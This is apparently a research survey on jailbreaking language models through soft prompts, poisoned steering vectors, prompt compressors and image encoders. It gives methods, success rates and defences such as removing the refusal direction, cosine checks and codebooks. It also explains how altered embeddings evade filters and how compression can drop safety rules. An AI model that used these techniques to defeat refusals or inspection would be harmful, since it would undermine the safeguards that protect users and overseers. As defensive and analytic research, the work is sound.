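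An attacker who optimizes a soft prompt and then replaces each vector with the nearest token will usually fail, because a token's distance from the vector is a poor guide to its loss. Suppose an embedding is a single number and the vocabulary has two tokens, at 0 and 1. The loss is 3 at the first token, 2 at the second and 0.1 at the best vector, 0.4. The nearest token to 0.4 is 0, which is the worse of the two. In a real prompt, the same thing can happen at every position.

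Researchers have tried to get around this. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) describes PEZ, a method that rounds the vectors to real tokens at every step, so that the search always uses the loss of actual text. PEZ performed poorly for jailbreaks in that paper's tests. *Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization for Defending Against Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs* (2026) outlines another method, which searches over the probability of each token appearing at each position, because probabilities can change smoothly.

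Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that finding the best text prompt is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Deciding whether a good enough prompt of reasonable length exists is just as hard in the worst case, even for a single question and answer. But an attacker needs only one prompt that works on one real model, and the proof relies on models constructed to be difficult. The proof also doesn't imply that searching for vectors is easy. A smooth loss can have many low points, and an attacker who follows the gradient may get stuck at a poor one.

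### The first large test

Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, attacked four open models of about 7 billion parameters: Llama 2, Vicuna, Mistral and LlamaGuard. They left the weights unchanged, added vectors after each harmful request and adjusted the vectors with the rule above. They computed new vectors for every request in one version of the attack, and in the other computed a single set for many requests and tested it on requests left out of the search.

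Attacks that used a separate vector for each request succeeded 100% of the time in every setting except one, where the rate was 99.4%. Attacks that used shared vectors also succeeded nearly 100% of the time on new requests. However, these figures count a request as a success if any of the answers collected during the search worked. When Schwinn and colleagues counted only the first answer with the target opening, the rate for Llama 2 fell as low as 68.5%.

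The search took nine steps on average to produce the target opening, which Schwinn and colleagues describe as four orders of magnitude faster than comparable token searches. The speed advantage is less certain than that figure suggests, because the comparison draws on other researchers' attacks. The paper's own experiments compared vectors with fine-tuning and included no token search.

The success rates also depended on a lenient test that mainly checked whether the answer contained a standard refusal phrase. The search optimizes only the opening of the answer, so a model can agree to help and then write something harmless. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the attack in *Embedding Poisoning* and judged complete answers. The success rate on Llama 2 dropped from nearly 100% to 74%, and the average over six models was 56.89%.

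In a second experiment, Schwinn and colleagues used a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. It answered 3.6% of questions about the books correctly, compared with 34.5% for the original model. The best vector attack raised this to 30.9%, which suggests that much of the knowledge remained. But asking each question 100 times without vectors, and with more randomness in the answers, raised it to 27.8%, so the vector attack was only slightly better than repeated asking.

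### Later attacks and the access they need

*Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) compared vector attacks with token searches on the same models and with the same judges. Its attack, PEO, changes the embeddings of the words already in the prompt without adding anything, and a penalty keeps the changes small. The attacker needs the model's embedding layer and gradients, and must be able to feed altered embeddings into the model. *JailBound* (2026) adds learned vectors at the start and also edits the embeddings of selected words.

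An answer counted as harmful only if both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 classified it as harmful. The table shows results on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests.

| Model | Edits embeddings (PEO) | Adds vectors (*Soft Prompt Threats*) | Swaps tokens (nanoGCG) | Builds a token suffix (BEAST) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 78.7% | 46.2% | 29.0% | 24.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 71.7% | 49.2% | 37.5% | 5.6% |
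| Qwen3 4B | 72.7% | 18.3% | 8.5% | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 75.6% | 18.1% | 23.5% | 15.2% |

PEO had the highest rate on all four models, both on this benchmark and on a second one, HarmBench. Text attacks sometimes beat the older vector attack. Token swapping did better on Llama 3.2 on both benchmarks, and BEAST did better on Vicuna on HarmBench (43.8% against 33.4%).

PEO also had more attempts than the other attacks, an advantage that has nothing to do with vectors. If its first attempt at a request failed, it tried up to three more times with a different target opening, while each of the other attacks had one attempt. Li and colleagues report first-attempt results only for the refusal-phrase test. By that test, PEO's first attempt succeeded on 47.7% of requests with Vicuna and 21.7% with Llama 2, well below token swapping at 81.4% and 55.4%, though it was ahead on the other two models.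 Li and colleagues show that the test is unreliable, with errors in both directions, but the figures suggest that the extra attempts account for some of PEO's lead.

In *Embedding Poisoning*, Yuan and colleagues assume an attacker with a different kind of access, a supplier who publishes an altered copy of an open model. The supplier leaves the weights unchanged but adds code to the file that recognises certain harmful questions and shifts the embedding of the most dangerous word before the model processes it. The supplier finds the shifts in advance by trial and error, without gradients.

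They found that as the shift grows, the model fairly predictably goes from refusing, to answering the harmful question, to losing track of the subject. Changing one of the thousands of numbers in the word's embedding was often enough. Across six open models, the attack succeeded on an average of 96.43% of 150 requests. It took an average of about 42 queries per request, ranging from 8 for Vicuna to 167 for Gemma 7B.

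Saglam and Kalogerias tried and failed to make answers more harmful without using gradients, but their search stayed near the original message. Some of the shifts in *Embedding Poisoning* were very large, with the average shift ranging from 0.12 for one model to 45 for another.

The 96.43% rate calls for some caution because the same set of classifiers guided the search and determined whether it had succeeded. An answer that the classifiers wrongly accepted would have ended the search and counted as a success. Text attacks also did well in this comparison. DRA, which only rewrites the prompt and needs no access to the weights, averaged 86.87%, about 30 points more than the method from *Soft Prompt Threats*.

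### What vectors can make a fixed model do

If a soft prompt could make a model do anything at all, an attacker who controlled it would have as much power as someone who could retrain the model. Petrov and colleagues looked for the limits by analysing attention layers, which pass information between positions in the text. At each position, an attention layer takes a weighted average of information from other positions, with weights that add up to 1. A soft prompt adds new positions to that average. For a single added vector, the layer's output becomes

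t′ = a × b + (1 − a) × t

Here t is the output without the soft prompt, b is a fixed vector computed from the soft prompt, and a is the share of attention that the soft prompt takes. Suppose a word originally gives 60%, 30% and 10% of its attention to three earlier words. If the soft prompt takes half, those shares become 30%, 15% and 5%. The soft prompt can only mix in b, and because the ratios stay the same, it cannot make the third word matter more than the first. Retraining can also change the ratios.

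This holds when the layer's other inputs are unchanged, as they are in the first layer. Later layers receive inputs that the soft prompt has already affected, so Petrov and colleagues also tested the idea on a small model trained only to sort numbers in ascending order. Fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order, but adding vectors at every layer did not. They conclude that soft prompts can bring out or combine skills a model already has, but may not be able to teach it new ones.

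Prefix-tuning adds vectors at every layer, which makes it more powerful than a soft prompt at the input alone. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) found a large drop in performance when only the input vectors could change. A generator that adds vectors at every layer, like the best version by Wu and colleagues, therefore gives an attacker who can control its output more ways to influence the model.

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) also finds that some limits of prompting can be overcome only by changing the weights. The paper treats a prompt as evidence about which of its training tasks the model is facing, so no prompt can help if the right task was not among them.

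Other proofs are less reassuring. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024) shows that a fairly small model can imitate a very wide range of functions given the right prefix. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) objects that such results rely on specially designed weights, so they may not apply to an ordinary model. Hsu and Lai (2026) avoid designed weights in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, proving that a soft prompt can make a single attention layer with random weights approximate a broad class of smooth functions. However, greater accuracy may require longer prompts, larger vectors or a wider layer, and a single random layer is very different from a trained language model.

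The limits probably give little protection against jailbreaks, because a model that refuses a harmful request can often answer it, and the attacker only has to bring out that ability. The limits matter more if an attacker wants the model to do something it never learned.

### The refusal direction

Small changes to a model's internal numbers can defeat its refusals partly because refusing depends on something quite simple. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues showed that a single direction in a model's activations largely controls whether it refuses. Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface*, estimate the direction by running the model on 128 harmless and 128 harmful prompts and recording the activations at one layer:

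r = average for harmless prompts − average for harmful prompts

Adding r moves the activations for a harmful request towards those for a harmless one, which makes the model less likely to refuse. The same vector with its sign reversed is called the refusal direction.

A steering vector comes from the same kind of subtraction. To make a model answer in Spanish, for example, a developer collects pairs of texts with and without an instruction to use Spanish, and subtracts the average activations:

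v = average with the instruction − average without it

Developers share these example texts and the finished vectors online. Aidakhmetov and colleagues asked whether a supplier could alter the texts so that v still produced Spanish but also pointed partly along r.

The attacker has white-box access and starts with 20 pairs of texts. A search adapted from GCG looks for word swaps that turn v towards r. It can change up to five tokens in each text, and only to words with similar embeddings, such as "concise" for "short". It does not change the instruction about Spanish. The search changed about 120 of the tokens in the 40 texts, or 4% to 6%.

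The researchers tried this with four effects (Spanish, French, lowercase letters and bold text) on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They measured the cosine of the angle between v and r, which is 0 for directions at right angles and 1 for identical ones. The clean vectors had cosines between −0.10 and 0.10, while the averages for the poisoned vectors ranged from 0.22 to 0.59.

With the poisoned vectors, the models answered 20% to 55% of harmful requests, which was 19 to 51 percentage points more than with clean vectors. The largest increase was for lowercase letters on Llama, from 4% to 55%. The poisoned vectors still produced the advertised effect, as the share of ordinary answers that showed it changed by no more than 11 points, and the largest changes were improvements. In one of the eight cases, lowercase letters on Gemma, even the clean vector worked only 14% of the time, so a user who tried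 it would probably have rejected it.

#### Removing the harmful part

A user who can estimate r can subtract the part of v that points along it:

v_safe = v − (v · r̂) r̂

Here r̂ is r scaled to length 1, and v · r̂ measures how far v extends in that direction. If r̂ is (0, 1) and v is (0.8, 0.5), the result is (0.8, 0). The first number, which carries the intended effect in this example, is unchanged.

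This removed about 82% of the difference in attack success between poisoned and clean vectors, and changed the advertised effect by at most 9 points. The remaining difference shows that some of the damage lies outside the single direction the researchers estimated.

A user could also reject any vector whose direction is too close to r. Aidakhmetov and colleagues tested such a check against an attacker who knew about it, using the case where the attack had worked best. Requiring the attacker to keep the vector's cosine with r at or below 0.10 cut the success rate from 55% to 5.7%, barely above the clean vector's 4.3%. This is good evidence for the check, though it comes from one effect on one small model. An attacker with a goal other than suppressing refusals might not need r.

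#### From shared texts to a user's history

The attacker in these experiments is a supplier who controls every example text, knows the weights and chooses how strongly to apply the vector. Nobody in the study computed a vector from a user's history, but the calculation is similar. The "style vector" in *SteerX* is the average difference between a user's own writing and neutral versions of it, so the user's past messages take the place of the example texts.

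Carefully worded messages could therefore plausibly weaken refusals in such a system. Each message would have less effect the more messages there are. In a set of 20 pairs, each pair makes up one-twentieth of the average, but in a history of 1,000 messages, each makes up one-thousandth. A user who writes the entire history has much more influence than an outsider who adds one document to it.

### Why soft prompts are hard to inspect

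A company can search a text prompt for suspicious words, have another model review it, or ask a person to read it. The obvious substitute for a soft prompt is to translate each vector into the nearest token and read the result, but this can fail badly. In PEO, the translation returned the original prompt word for word on all four models. Saglam and Kalogerias got the same result when they altered embeddings to make answers safer.

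Rounding a vector to the nearest word discards the small differences that changed the model's behaviour, which is also why the shortcut in the attacker's search failed. This is a problem for an attacker who needs to produce text, but it helps one who wants to hide an attack from a reader.

In PEO, the user's message still asks for something harmful in plain words, so a filter that checks messages for harmful requests could block it. However, the filter can't detect that the embeddings no longer match the words.

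Software could compare each vector with the model's embedding table and flag any that don't match exactly. That would catch PEO in a system that normally accepts only text. In a system that uses soft prompts, legitimate vectors don't match the table either, so the check would flag everything.

Reading the example texts behind a vector doesn't help much in detecting tampering. Aidakhmetov and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to look for harmful or altered passages in their example texts. It flagged all 128 openly harmful control prompts and none of the clean texts, but only 17 of the 960 poisoned texts (1.8%). Most of those 17 were versions of a single sentence that the swaps had accidentally made alarming. A user can also recompute the vector from the published texts, but this confirms only that the supplier calculated it correctly.

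The more reliable method is to apply the vector and see how the model responds to harmful requests. Testing a shared vector once takes little compute. But if each of a million users has their own soft prompt, testing every prompt with 100 requests means generating 100 million answers, and the company would have to repeat the test whenever the prompts changed.

### What an attacker with this access could do anyway

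Critics of this argument say that the attacker does not need soft prompts. Most of the attacks above require the model's weights to compute the vectors, and all of them require some way to insert vectors, example texts or code into a running system. Someone who has the weights and runs the model on their own computer can instead fine-tune it until it stops refusing harmful requests written in ordinary text.

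Schwinn and colleagues' own comparison supports this objection. Fine-tuning Llama 2 for 50 steps led it to comply with 88.8% of harmful requests. Shared vectors reached the same rate after 30 steps and 93.6% after 90. The vectors also needed less memory and no examples of harmful answers. These savings matter little to someone who has to do the work only once. By the formula used earlier, vectors can add at most 11.2 percentage points to fine-tuning's 88.8%.

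Comparing vectors with token swapping also overstates their advantage for attackers, because token swapping is not necessarily the best way to search for a text jailbreak. The strongest automated attacks by Nasr and colleagues mostly used language models to write and revise whole passages instead of swapping tokens one at a time. A customer of a service that accepts only text can use those attacks but can't submit a vector, so the ease of searching for vectors doesn't help that customer.

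This objection is convincing when people attack their own copy of a model. It also applies to *Embedding Poisoning*, because a supplier who can put code into a model file could publish a fine-tuned model instead. The altered file leaves the weights intact, so it might pass a check of the weights alone, but running a stranger's code exposes the user to more serious risks than jailbreaks.

The objection is weaker when the attacker and the owner of the model are different people. A user might download the official weights, confirm that they match the published version, and then add a steering vector from somebody else. The vector's supplier can't fine-tune that user's model, so they can attack it only through the vector. Aidakhmetov and colleagues note that people already share vectors and that llama.cpp, a popular program for running open models, can load them with a single command-line option.

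A company could also let customers submit vectors without giving them the model's weights. Petrov and colleagues mention that some researchers have called for services to accept prefixes instead of text prompts. A customer of such a service could not fine-tune the model, and would have no gradients if the weights were secret. The trial-and-error search in *Embedding Poisoning* suggests that the customer might still find harmful vectors, although Yuan and colleagues tested only open models. If the service ran an open model, the customer could first compute the vectors on a private copy.

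With a prompt generator, the user supplies text and the system computes the vectors. An attacker therefore doesn't need write access, but one who can only write text loses the free choice of vectors that made the search easy for Schwinn, Li and their colleagues. That attacker has to search through discrete words for ones that the generator will turn into harmful vectors.

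## How much of a soft prompt an attacker can control by writing text

In the attacks that make soft prompts look vulnerable, the attacker changes the vectors directly, as in newer work such as *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations* (2026). With a prompt generator, the attacker can only write text. Whether the results still apply depends on which vectors text can produce and how hard it is to find text that produces a harmful one.

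### Counting the reachable prompts

Let U be the set of texts the attacker can supply, and let h be everything else the generator reads. The reachable set is then

R = {G(u, h) : u in U}

Let H be the set of soft prompts that make the main model answer a particular harmful request. An attack through the generator exists only if R and H overlap, meaning that some text u in U gives a soft prompt in H. The free-vector attacks quickly found members of H on several open models, but they did not involve a generator, so they don't show whether R and H overlap.

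R, the set of soft prompts the attacker can reach, is tiny compared with the set of all soft prompts. If the attacker can write 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are (10⁵)⁵⁰ = 10²⁵⁰ possible texts, and the generator produces at most one soft prompt from each. A soft prompt of ten vectors, each with 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers, has 10 × 4,096 × 16 = 655,360 bits, so it can take about 10^197,283 values. The attacker can reach at most one in 10^197,033 of them.

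That small fraction is not evidence of safety. Ten tokens of ordinary text can fill the same ten positions with only 10⁵⁰ combinations of embeddings, an even smaller share, yet those combinations include everything anyone can say to the model in ten tokens. Engineers also train the generator to produce vectors that change what the model does, so its outputs are concentrated among vectors the model responds to rather than spread randomly.

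Even if only one in 10¹⁰⁰ reachable prompts were harmful, there would be 10¹⁵⁰ harmful ones. An attacker would never find one by guessing at random, but might with a good search method. The number of reachable prompts is therefore not enough to determine whether a harmful one is reachable or how hard it is to reach.

The count also depends on the design. A user's history can be much longer than 50 tokens, and at about 39,500 tokens there are as many possible texts as possible values of the ten vectors. A narrow generator reduces the count. The first layer of the generator in the earlier example passes on 16 numbers of 16 bits each, or 256 bits in total. That generator can produce at most 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, different prompts, however long the history is.

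### A generator simple enough to solve

A very simple generator shows what matters more than the count. Suppose it encodes the user's text as a list u of two numbers, and multiplies u by a fixed matrix W to get a soft prompt s of three numbers:

s = Wu

Assume that u has length at most 1, and that the prompt becomes more harmful the further it extends in one direction, r, which also has length 1. The attacker wants to make r · s as large as possible. Moving W to the other side of the product gives

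r · (Wu) = (Wᵀr) · u

Wᵀr is a fixed vector with two entries. Its dot product with u is largest when u has length 1 and points in the same direction as Wᵀr, where it equals the length of Wᵀr.

Let the rows of W be (0.6, 0), (0, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.4), and let r be (0, 0, 1). Then Wᵀr is (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5. The attacker reaches 0.5 with u = (0.6, 0.8), which gives s = (0.36, 0.16, 0.5). A user whose text gives u = (0.8, −0.6) produces s = (0.48, −0.12, 0), which has no push towards harm.

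An attacker who could write s directly, with the same length of about 0.64, would point it entirely along r and get a push of 0.64. An attacker who has to go through the generator gets roughly a fifth less. Both attackers succeed if the model stops refusing at a push of 0.4, but only the one who writes s directly succeeds if it stops at 0.6.

The limit of 0.5 assumes that the attacker can choose any u, but real sentences produce only certain values of u. If the attacker had just three sentences, which the encoder turned into (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6), the pushes would be 0.3, 0.4 and 0.48. No sentence can exceed the limit, and the attacker has to search for sentences that come close to it.

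A developer who knows r can remove it from the generator:

W_safe = W − r(rᵀW)

In this example, the subtraction replaces the third row of W with zeros. The push is then zero for every u, so no wording can help the attacker. But the generator also loses any useful information the third number carried.

#### Why real networks are harder

Real generators are more complicated than a single matrix, but a developer can still apply the repair to any of them by subtracting the part of s that lies along r after the generator has run. The ceiling does change, because the gradient of a complicated generator shows only how the push responds to a small change in u, and a large change can have a quite different effect.

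The main model is a harder problem because it passes the soft prompt through many layers, which can create the harmful direction even when the prompt has no component along r. Suppose that a layer multiplies the first two numbers of s and adds the result along r. After the repair, the attacker's text still gives (0.36, 0.16, 0), so the layer adds about 0.06 along r. Choosing u to increase this amount would raise it only slightly in this example, but a real model has billions of such interactions.

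Developers also have to estimate r, and harm may not lie along one direction. When Aidakhmetov and colleagues subtracted an estimated direction from poisoned steering vectors, about 18% of the extra attack success remained.

### Ordinary compression can weaken refusals

Prompt compressors are the closest working systems to a personal soft-prompt generator. A soft compressor reads a long text and replaces it with a few vectors to save computing time. Engineers usually train it to preserve meaning, for example by checking whether a model can reconstruct the original text from the vectors.

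*Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (Nguyen and Lin, 2026) tested whether models still refuse plainly worded harmful requests that have gone through such a compressor. It used ICAE (the In-Context Autoencoder), which produces a fixed number of vectors, and ARC-Encoder, which produces more vectors for longer texts. The main model received only the vectors, and another model judged whether each response was a refusal. The table gives the share of harmful requests refused without and with compression.

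| Model and compressor | Nguyen and Lin's own requests | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.2, ICAE | 62.8% → 10.9% | 57.5% → 16.5% | 62.7% → 20.4% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3, ARC | 20.5% → 9.0% | 28.5% → 23.5% | 42.9% → 31.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, ICAE | 97.4% → 85.9% | 99.0% → 77.0% | 99.6% → 91.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC | 96.2% → 36.5% | 84.0% → 47.5% | 93.5% → 70.2% |

Refusals fell in all 12 comparisons without any optimisation. This is direct evidence that a generator can produce prompts that get past a model's refusals, and that an attacker may not need to search for them.

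Nguyen and Lin attribute the fall to a difference in training. Safety training teaches the main model to refuse in response to certain patterns in text. Training rewards the compressor for preserving meaning but never penalises it for losing the features that trigger a refusal. To test this explanation, they estimated a refusal direction at each layer from uncompressed requests and measured how far the activations extended along it. For harmful requests that the model normally refused, the values were strongly positive. After compression with ICAE, the values became negative in both Mistral and Llama 2.

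The Llama 2 result doesn't fit this explanation well. The model's activations along the refusal direction collapsed, yet it still refused 77% to 91% of the compressed requests. Either the model can also refuse in some other way, or a direction estimated from ordinary text gives misleading readings for vectors. In either case, a developer who removed or restored one direction would have less control over the model's behaviour than the simple generator suggests.

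The experiment also counts refusals rather than harmful answers. An irrelevant response would count as a failure to refuse, so useful harmful answers could have increased by less than refusals fell.

Nguyen and Lin's setup favours the attacker more than most products do, because they compressed the whole request and withheld the original words from the model. Developers normally compress a long document and leave the user's question as text. Similarly, the generator in a personalised system would turn the user's history into vectors, and the model would still read the current request in words. The results show that vectors can carry a harmful request without triggering a refusal, but not that vectors made from a history can stop the model from refusing a request it can read.

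### Steering a compressor on purpose

In *CompressionAttack*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to control a compressor's output. In their threat model, the attacker publishes material that an AI agent will later retrieve, such as a web page, a PDF or tool documentation. The attacker sees only the main model's responses and has no access to its weights or to the compressor's training data. The changes to the published text must be too slight for a reader to notice.

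One attack targets compressors that output text, and another targets compressors that output vectors. The text compressors, LLMLingua and Selective Context, shorten a passage by deleting its most predictable words. The attack on them, HardCom, slightly changes spelling, wording or punctuation to make a chosen word more or less predictable, so that the compressor deletes or keeps it. A phone maker could use this to make the compressor delete mentions of a rival's best features. The attacker doesn't need the compressor's weights, because another language model can estimate which words are predictable.

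The attack on vectors, SoftCom, is nearer to the question about soft prompts. The attacker picks a target text and compresses it, which gives a set of vectors, h_target. The attacker then adjusts the original input until its own compressed vectors, h, point in nearly the same direction:

minimise −cos(h, h_target)

If the attacker only wants to spoil the answer, the search instead moves h as far as possible from its original direction. Liu and colleagues tested SoftCom on ICAE and on AutoCompressors, a design in which the main model compresses its own input. The "added" columns give results for a version that appends material to the input, and the "edited" columns for a version that changes the existing input.

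| Attacker's goal | ICAE, added | ICAE, edited | AutoCompressors, added | AutoCompressors, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the model choose a particular product | 35% | 46% | 40% | 38% |
| Stop the model choosing its original favourite | 96% | 96% | 80% | 83% |
| Make the model answer a question wrongly | 73% | 86% | 89% | 98% |

Liu and colleagues also call the first two rows preference flip rates. Without an attack, the rates were 8% and 10% for the product tasks, and 16% and 37% for wrong answers. The search took 11 to 26 seconds per input on one graphics card.

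#### Damage is easier than control

The high rates in the table may reflect damage more than control. Each product test offered five products, so if an attack destroyed so much information that the model picked one at random, the model would abandon its original favourite 80% of the time and choose the attacker's product 20% of the time. Rates of 80% to 96% for the easier goal, making the model abandon its favourite, are therefore compatible with a compressor that stopped working properly. Rates of 35% to 46% for the harder goal, making the model choose the attacker's product, are above the 20% expected from random choice and suggest some steering, though not very precise.

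In the tests with questions, any wrong answer counted as a successful attack. AutoCompressors led to wrong answers 37% of the time without the attack, so the attack added 61 percentage points to reach 98%.

To jailbreak a model, an attacker has to move the prompt away from whatever triggers a refusal while keeping enough of the request for the model to give a useful answer. Nguyen and Lin found that the first can happen by accident. SoftCom's results don't show how often an attacker could do both, because its goals were all biased choices or wrong answers, and none of its tests used a request the model was trained to refuse.

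#### The access SoftCom needs

SoftCom needs the compressor's gradients. Under its threat model, the attacker can't see the main model's weights, but with AutoCompressors the main model and the compressor are the same network, so an attacker with the gradients for one has them for both. As argued earlier, someone with that much access to their own copy of a model could fine-tune it instead. An outsider who wants to influence another person's agent still has a reason to attack the compressor if the agent uses an open one.

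SoftCom's search also isn't limited to ordinary text. In one version, each position in the input holds a weighted average of token embeddings, so it can be 60% one word and 40% another. In another, the search adds small changes directly to the embeddings. The method never converts the result back into words, though the tests of whether a filter would detect the attack treat it as text. If the success rates in the table come from blended embeddings, they apply to an attacker who can set the compressor's input vectors directly, and text on a real web page would probably succeed less often.

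HardCom produces ordinary text and gave the attacker more control. With Llama 3.1 8B as the main model, it promoted the attacker's product in 63% to 70% of cases, while no older attack exceeded 41%. But these results are for compressors that output text, not soft prompts. HardCom also caused fewer wrong answers with some of the larger main models, averaging 40% with Qwen3 32B compared with 77% with Llama 2 7B.

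#### Detection

A common filter flags text to which a small language model assigns a low probability. In most tests, it caught less than 5% of the altered inputs. It did best when the attacker was promoting a product, catching 13% of SoftCom's edits and 12% of one kind of HardCom change. Liu and colleagues also used GPT-4o mini to judge whether the text looked natural, and it caught between 4% and 10% of SoftCom's inputs and up to 17% of HardCom's.

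These figures show that two general-purpose filters, neither of which checked the compressor's output, don't work well. A developer using a text compressor could compare the shortened text with the original to check that the main facts are still there. The comparison is harder with vectors because nobody can read them.

#### Attacks without the compressor's weights

*When Compression Becomes an Attack Surface* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes COMA, an attack that needs less access. The same four researchers wrote both papers, which are probably versions of one project. COMA's attacker tunes the changes on their own compressors and language models, then uses those changes against a system they can't inspect. The attack succeeded in 71% of cases on average across three tasks and six compressors, compared with 21% for the best alternative.

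COMA comes closer to a safety failure than the earlier attacks. Some agents compress trusted and untrusted material together into a fixed amount of space. If 1,000 words of instructions and a 1,000-word web page have to share 400 words, a page that takes up 350 leaves only 50 for the instructions. An attacker can use this to make the compressor drop the developer's safety rules without putting any instructions in the page. Developers can avoid this particular problem by keeping the system prompt out of the compressor.

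*Out of Sight* (Wang, 2026) uses a similar method to protect writers from AI systems that collect their work without permission. The method, CAPE, inserts invisible characters into a web page. Human readers see no change, but an agent that compresses the page loses much of its content. CAPE first finds characters that disrupt an open compressor, then adapts them to a closed one with a limited number of queries. In tests that included GitHub Copilot, a commercial coding assistant, accuracy on later tasks fell by up to 59.7%.

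CAPE is good evidence that typed characters alone can disrupt a compressor whose weights are secret. However, the attack is designed only to destroy information, which is the easier goal. It also assumes that the agent passes the page to the compressor unchanged, so software that removes invisible characters could stop it.

### Images as a comparison

Models that accept images contain another kind of generator, a network called an image encoder. It turns a picture into a list of vectors, which the language model receives alongside the embeddings of the user's words. An attacker who supplies a picture can't write these vectors directly, just as a user of a prompt generator can't.

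Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient LLM-Jailbreaking by Introducing Visual Modality*, attacked Llama 2 by connecting an image encoder to it, leaving the model's weights unchanged, and searching for changes to a picture that would make the model begin its answer by agreeing to help. Their goal was the same as in the soft-prompt attacks, but they followed the gradient one step further back, through the encoder to the pixels. They limited how much each picture could change.

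So a network between the attacker and the vectors is not much protection on its own. Pictures are an imperfect comparison for text, however, because pixel values vary almost continuously. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers with 256 levels each, which allows about 10^362,500 pictures. An attacker can raise one number by a single level and, if the result improves slightly, continue in the same direction. The smallest change to a text usually replaces a token, which can alter the vectors a lot. Niu and colleagues give this as the reason pictures are easier to search than words.

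They then converted the vectors back into text by listing several of the nearest tokens for each vector and combining tokens from these lists at random to make many candidate texts. They report that this method jailbroke Llama 2 more often and more efficiently than earlier token searches. Replacing each vector with its single nearest token usually fails, but a large pool of candidates gives the attacker many chances. Niu and colleagues also think that their image encoder helped, because training it to match pictures with captions kept its vectors near those for real words. A prompt generator trained on text might also produce vectors near those for real words, which would help an attacker search for text that reproduces a harmful soft prompt.

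Harmful vectors can also affect a model after they are removed. *Visual Memory Attacks Can Persist Through The KV Cache* (2026) applied one attack method to both soft prompts and images, then measured its success after removing them from the conversation. As a model reads, it stores intermediate results in a "KV cache" so that it doesn't have to process the same material again. When the conversation's text was kept the same, the attack worked only with a cache built from the harmful input. A service that finds a bad soft prompt mid-session would therefore have to clear the cache as well as delete the prompt.

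Vision systems often compress too, by discarding the image vectors that seem least important. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models under Visual Token Compression* found that this can make a model look more robust than it is, because existing attacks spread their changes over vectors that the compressor discards. An attack called CAGE, which concentrates on the vectors likely to survive, revealed greater weaknesses. *Less Is More -- Until It Breaks* (2026) proposes an attack that leaves the model's behaviour normal until compression is switched on, so a safety test that bypassed the compressor would miss it.

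### Generators built for personalisation

There appears to be no published attack on a soft-prompt or weight generator built for personalisation, so this section relies on evidence from compressors and images. How well that evidence applies depends on the steps between the user's words and the model.

In the phone system by Augenstein and colleagues, the hypernetwork takes examples of the owner's queries and preferred responses as input. An attacker with the weights could probably trace a gradient from the main model's answer, back through the hypernetwork, to each word in those examples. As in an ordinary token search, the attacker would use the gradient to choose which words to swap, but couldn't move between words in small steps. The free-vector results, where searches took only a few steps, are therefore a poor guide to how long this would take.

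In Profile-to-PEFT, by Tan and colleagues, a language model first summarises the user's history. A gradient doesn't pass cleanly through a written summary, because the model chooses one word at a time. An attacker would have to rely on trial and error, or on a claim plausible enough to survive the summary, which is how false memories survive paraphrasing in text systems.

Weight generators also differ from the simple example in their effect. Each LoRA adds the product of two matrices, B and A, to a layer's weights, so if an attacker's text doubled every number in both matrices, the change to the layer would be four times as large. A weight change can also alter which words a layer attends to most. Petrov and colleagues pointed out that a soft prompt can't do this in a model's first layer. But a hypernetwork trained to imitate writing styles might produce only a narrow range of weight changes,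 and nobody seems to have measured that range.

As with steering vectors, averaging over a long history would limit an outsider's influence. If the simple generator averaged the encodings of 20 messages, someone who wrote one of them could add at most 0.5 / 20 = 0.025 to the push.

### Restricting what the generator can produce

R depends on G, so developers can change R by changing G. The easiest restriction to analyse is a codebook, a fixed list of vectors from which the generator has to build every prompt.

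*Vector-Quantized Input-Contextualized Soft Prompts for Natural Language Understanding* (Bhardwaj, Saha and colleagues, 2022) introduces such a system, called VIP, designed to make generated prompts more stable. A small network computes a vector from the input for each position in the prompt. VIP then draws several entries from the codebook at random, with those closest to the computed vector more likely to be drawn, and averages them. It adds the average to a vector that is the same for every input and passes the result to the main model.

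Suppose the codebook has 256 entries and the prompt has ten positions. With one draw per position, the generator can produce 256¹⁰, or about 10²⁴, prompts. With two draws, each position has 32,896 possible averages, which allows about 10⁴⁵ prompts. Both totals are far below 10^197,283, but still far too many prompts to test one by one.

The codebook helps because an average can't exceed its largest member. If the entries' values along a harmful direction range from −0.2 to 0.3, no text can make the generated part of any position exceed 0.3. An engineer can establish this with 256 short calculations, without examining any inputs. The engineer can also subtract the harmful direction from all 256 entries and from the fixed vectors, which removes it from every prompt the generator can produce. This repair has the same weakness as in the simple example, which is that the main model may respond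 badly to a combination of entries that look harmless separately.

The restriction didn't reduce accuracy in Bhardwaj and colleagues' tests. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks, VIP averaged 69.1, compared with 66.7 for the same system without the codebook, 67.7 for a fixed soft prompt, and 74.2 for retraining the whole model. But those tasks have standard answers, and a few hundred shared vectors may not capture what distinguishes one person from another. Bhardwaj and colleagues also weren't studying attacks, so their results don't show whether their codebook contained harmful entries.

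A simpler restriction is to limit the length of each generated vector, which also limits how far it can push in any direction. The limit would need to be much stricter for some models than for others, since the average shift that Yuan and colleagues needed to break refusals was hundreds of times larger for one model than for another. A limit that protected the most sensitive model might leave no room for personalisation.

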